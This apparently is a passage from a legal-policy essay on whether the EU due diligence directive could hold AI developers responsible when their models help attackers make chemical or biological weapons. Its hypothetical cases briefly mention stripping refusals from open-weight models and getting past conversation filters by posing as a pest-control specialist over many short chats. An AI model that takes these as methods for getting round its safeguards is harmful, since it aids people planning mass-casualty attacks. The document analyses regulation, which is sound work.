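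The European Commission has supported this reading. Its 2024 questions and answers, *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, address harm that products and services cause "through their use". Companies must identify such harm where it is linked to their own operations, and change the design of their products or services if necessary.

The directive's articles also offer some support. Companies must take account of risks "at the level of" products and services, and may have to change their "design and distribution practices". Since the 2026 amendment, they must also consult individuals whose rights their products and services could directly affect.

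The drafting history supports the opposing case. The Commission's original proposal covered the use of products, but the Council removed use from the text, and campaigners asked for it to be restored. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* mentioned generative AI tools among the products whose sellers should examine their customers, and *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* (2023) repeated the call as negotiations ended. Legislators who heard this argument and still left use out of the chain probably didn't intend two undefined words to include it.

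The broad reading could also go too far. Every company designs and sells its products, so every misuse would be linked to its own operations in some way. A company that sells kitchen knives, for example, would have to consider stabbings. The Commission's answers use the phrase "linked to", but Article 8 refers to harm "arising from" own operations, which suggests a closer connection. The answers don't bind courts, and they predate the 2026 amendment.

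Practitioners remain unsure how far the directive covers misuse by customers. *EU CSDDD Finalized* (2026), by BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, calls this "not entirely clear", though it lists discriminatory AI systems among the harms companies must address.

For a hosted model, the own-operations reading is the stronger one. The AI developer's computers write each answer to the attacker's questions, whereas a knife maker does nothing further after the sale. It would therefore be strange to describe an answer as something only the customer did. The attack is still the customer's act, so a court would have to decide whether the deaths arise from the answer. That link is easier to accept the closer the answer comes to solving the attacker's particular problem.

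A company that buys access under a commercial agreement is a business partner, so the limits on the chain apply to it. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately excluded what business customers do with its service. If that argument held, the directive would cover a lone subscriber planning an attack more clearly than a front company doing the same thing, which makes little sense. Treating the model's answers as the developer's own operations in both cases would be more consistent.

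The Commission could address this question in its 2027 guidelines. The guidelines would not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which would have the final word, but national authorities would probably follow them.

### A hosted model helps an attacker

Suppose the developer in the chatbot example exceeds the turnover threshold, and a court accepts that the model's answers are part of the developer's own operations. The subscriber used the model to solve a problem with a toxic chemical and then released the chemical in a crowded building.

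If the Annex merely cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the developer could deny any breach on the grounds that it didn't know about the plan. Under the model entry, its ignorance would not matter, and the remaining issue would be whether its AI materially helped. Repeating a published safety sheet would not count as material help, but working out why the attacker's mixture had failed probably would.

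The directive applies a separate foreseeability test only to human rights that the Annex does not name. But a company has to act on harms that it identified or should have identified, and a developer that tests its models for weapons uplift would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that harm. Running no tests would not excuse a company either, because Article 8 requires it to take appropriate measures to identify harms.

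The outcome then depends on which measures were appropriate. Contractual assurances, the usual tool for suppliers, would do little to stop someone planning a murder. More useful measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations, investigating suspicious accounts and restricting the most dangerous capabilities to verified researchers. These fit the directive's references to changes in operational processes and design.

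Suppose a developer screens conversations about toxic chemicals, tests its filters regularly and investigates the accounts they flag. An attacker still gets through by posing as a pest control specialist over many short conversations, and people die. That developer has probably complied. A second developer had a similar filter but switched it off because paying customers complained. It probably hasn't complied, even though nobody there knew the attacker existed.

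The first developer's position relies on recital 19 of the original directive, which describes the main duties as "obligations of means". Recital 40 of the 2026 amendment adds that a company can miss a harm, and so fail to prevent it, without breaking the law. An annex entry that imports a weapons treaty would therefore require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but not to guarantee prevention.

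The developer would have to keep its measures up to date, reviewing them at least every five years, and without undue delay after a significant change or when it has reason to believe that new risks have arisen. A much more capable model would normally trigger a review, so a large developer might have to reassess its safeguards several times a year.

### A stranger alters an open-weight model

In the second case, a large developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then publishes its weights. A stranger removes the refusals and posts the altered version online, and an attacker downloads it and runs it at home.

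The stranger and the attacker are not the developer's suppliers or distributors, and neither works on its behalf, so their conduct is outside both its own operations and its chain of activities. Any duty must therefore apply to what the developer did itself, which was to train the model and decide to release it.

The connection to the harm is weaker here than with a hosted model, because the developer did not write the answers and someone else deliberately removed its protections. But developers know that people remove refusals from open models. If the developer could predict this and the release was irreversible, the alteration doesn't fully break the connection.

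The model entry would cover the release if the altered model gave material help. A court would then have to ask what the original model contributed. The release might have added nothing if a dozen other open models could have given the same answer, but the developer's contribution would be much clearer if its model was far better at biology than any other open model.

The appropriate measures would therefore be those a developer can take before publishing the model's weights, such as filtering the training data, testing for the worst case as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or choosing to offer the model only as a hosted service. The directive's reference to distribution practices could support even a hosted-only restriction, but an authority would have to weigh it against the benefits of open release for researchers and small companies.

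The definition of severity includes how far anyone can restore the situation after the harm, and no one can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. This supports stricter testing before releasing a model's weights openly than before offering a hosted model. A supervisory authority can adopt interim measures when there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm, but it would have to act before the weights went online.

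### A supplier handles dangerous biological data

For the third case, suppose a developer hires a small laboratory company to write and grade difficult questions about pathogens, which the developer uses to test its safeguards. The company stores the answers on a poorly protected server, and an employee sells them to someone planning an attack.

The directive works best when a supplier prepares tests for an AI model. The chain of activities includes upstream partners who help develop a product or service, and preparing tests is part of developing the model. The developer must meet the size threshold, but the supplier can be any size. Coverage of the supplier's work doesn't depend on how the dispute about customers' use is settled.

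Only citing the weapons conventions would still leave a gap, because Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention concerns agents, toxins and delivery equipment, and it is doubtful that test answers count. The model entry's phrase "product or service" is also an imperfect fix, because the supplier provided a service to the developer, while the attacker got the data from a dishonest employee. A careful drafter would add a failure to secure information that could materially help someone make a weapon.

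With that change, the usual tools of due diligence would work. The developer could insist on encrypted storage and limit access to named staff. If it used an outside auditor to check the supplier's security, it would generally have to pay for the audit because the supplier is small. As with the clothing company's mill, suspending the contract would be a last resort.

Under the directive, the developer can request information from a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get that information another way. A partner never has to reveal classified information, or other information whose disclosure would threaten a state's essential security interests. These limits could matter if the laboratory also worked for a defence ministry.

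If only the supplier caused the harm, the developer would not have to provide a remedy. But a developer that sent dangerous data to a supplier without checking the supplier's security would struggle to argue that the supplier alone caused the harm.

### A distributor resells access

In the last case, a company buys access to a developer's hosted model and resells it under its own brand. It asks its customers no questions and ignores the developer's warnings. One of those customers plans an attack.

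A distributor is part of the chain of activities only if it acts on the developer's behalf, and a reseller that buys access to a hosted model for its own business may not be doing so. Such access also looks more like a service than a product, and recital 26 excludes downstream partners for services from the chain.

A developer that sold copies of its model for customers to run on their own computers would find this argument harder to make, because a copy of software is more like a product. A recital of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, reproduced by Lexaris, treats software as a product even when a company supplies it online as a service. But that definition applies only to liability for defective products and would not determine what "product" means in the due diligence directive.

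The reseller's place in the chain matters less if the model still runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer remains responsible for its own operations. The developer may not know who the final users are, but it can see their requests. It can therefore screen the reseller's traffic, demand better customer checks or cut off access.

Some large cloud companies host other developers' models on their own systems, which generate the answers. A host the size of Microsoft would itself be in scope. The worst gap appears when a small company hosts the model, because that company falls below the threshold and the developer may have little control over the system or little information about its users. Amending the definition to include resale of AI services would help only if the developer also kept enough control to act.

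### Fines and compensation

The 3% limit on fines replaced a rule requiring each state's maximum to be at least 5% of worldwide turnover. ClientEarth argues that states may still choose a higher maximum, because the directive does not list penalties among the matters on which national laws must be identical. This is doubtful because recital 48 of the amendment refers to a "uniform maximum limit".

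Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. In setting a fine, an authority must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the severity of the harm, earlier violations and what the company gained or saved. A developer that removed a safeguard to cut costs could therefore expect a higher fine than one whose safeguard failed.

The fine may be hard to collect. Bueno and colleagues point out that EU authorities cannot investigate at a company's headquarters in the United States or China, and they question how a member state would enforce a penalty there. A foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU, and the largest developers have subsidiaries and customers there, which gives authorities some leverage. But the most important evidence, such as internal test results, may be in California.

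Anyone, including a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous answers, can report substantiated concerns to an authority. People with a legitimate interest can ask a court to review the authority's response.

Compensation now depends mainly on national law, but the directive still sets some minimum rules. If a national court holds a company liable for failing in its due diligence, the victims must receive full compensation. People bringing claims must have at least five years to sue, and courts must be able to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. ClientEarth concludes from these rules that every member state must still have some form of civil liability for breaches.

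Under EU rules on cross-border claims, a court usually applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. Claims by victims of an attack in Germany would therefore usually fall under German law, even if the developer were American and the subscriber lived in France.

Claimants would also have to prove that the developer's failure caused their injuries. Access to the attacker's conversations would help, but a court might find that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Studies of uplift are unlikely to settle this, because they measure average effects on groups of people, and a court would have to decide what one attacker could have done without the model.

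The revised Product Liability Directive may offer victims an easier claim. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and victims must prove that a defect caused the damage but not that anyone was at fault. Its recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers but exclude information from the definition of a product. A victim would therefore argue that the software was defective because it lacked safeguards, and the developer would argue that the dangerous answer was only information.

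### What the entry would add

The main argument for a weapons entry is that companies would have a duty to take precautions, which a supervisory authority could enforce without proving intent. The authority would need to show only that a company failed to take appropriate measures, even if no one there knew what a customer was planning. It could intervene before an attack, when a prosecutor would have no crime to charge.

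The entry would also help companies set priorities. When a company can't deal with every risk at once, it must rank them by severity and likelihood. A biological attack could kill many people and couldn't be undone, so it should rank high on severity.

Likelihood poses a bigger problem. The 2026 amendment requires an in-depth assessment where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe". A developer could reasonably conclude that its model is far more likely to violate someone's privacy than to help with a weapon. If "and" means that harm must meet both conditions, a rare catastrophe might never receive an in-depth assessment. The directive also bars fining a company merely for failing to address a less significant harm. The Commission could solve this by explaining in its guidelines that very severe harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely. A weapons entry would strengthen the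 case for such guidance, but would not by itself change the test.

How much the entry would add also depends on whether the right to life already covers deaths from AI-assisted weapons. If it does, the entry would mostly provide certainty. It would establish that companies cannot use ignorance as a defence, and it would cover weapons that harm people without killing them. These gains matter, but they are smaller than the absence of the weapons treaties from the Annex might suggest.

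Developers would first object that the EU AI Act already deals with this risk. Under Article 1(3) of the due diligence directive, a more specific EU law prevails if it conflicts with the directive and pursues the same objectives. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, from the London research institute BIICL, notes that companies may use this rule to argue that complying with the AI Act is enough. Its example is hiring software, but the same argument applies to weapons.

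The objection is only partly right. Two laws can overlap without conflicting, and a developer can use its AI Act assessment of a model for due diligence too. The directive would add checks on suppliers, a complaints procedure and clearer access to compensation. But the central task is deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and the AI Act gives that to an office that specialises in AI. A national authority that usually examines factories and supply chains would be poorly placed to review that office's decisions. Legislators could reduce this problem by presuming that a developer's safeguards are appropriate if they meet the AI Act's standards, while leaving suppliers and remedies to the due diligence directive.

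Critics could also call the entry too vague. "Materially helps" has no settled meaning for AI, and the companies that must apply it disagree about how to measure uplift. According to the Commission's 2024 answers, the Annex includes only environmental treaties with requirements precise enough for companies to apply directly. A ban on making chemical weapons meets that standard, but a ban on unknowingly helping someone else make them is much less precise. Guidelines could define material help using tests of model capability, as the AI Act's Code of Practice does. But they would need frequent revision, and a company should not be fined billions of dollars over a standard it could not have understood at the time.

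Secrecy is a more practical concern, because the directive requires public statements and consultation with people whose rights are at stake. A clothing company can publish the risks it found in its factories without making them worse, but an AI developer that published which questions defeat its filters would help attackers. The directive protects trade secrets and requires authorities to keep professional secrets, but its rules on annual statements contain no exception for weapons information. The Commission has until 31 March 2029 to specify what those statements must contain, and it could let developers give such details to authorities only.

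Almost anyone could be the victim of a chemical attack, so the developer has no obvious group to consult. Under the directive, a company should already consult experts when it cannot effectively consult the people affected. For weapons risks, those experts would include biosecurity researchers and chemical weapons specialists.

The most serious objection is that the directive leaves out many AI developers. According to ClientEarth, the 2026 amendment reduced its scope to about 1,000 corporate groups. Mistral is not among them, nor are most start-ups or foreign developers with few European sales. An attacker refused by a large company's chatbot could use a small company's model instead.

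The AI Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, is a better fit than one based on turnover. A person's ability to make a weapon does not depend on the model developer's turnover, and a computing threshold can cover a small company with a dangerous model. Supporters can answer that covering the largest developers first is sensible because they tend to have the most capable models and the most users. The 2031 review must also consider lower thresholds and special rules for high-risk sectors.
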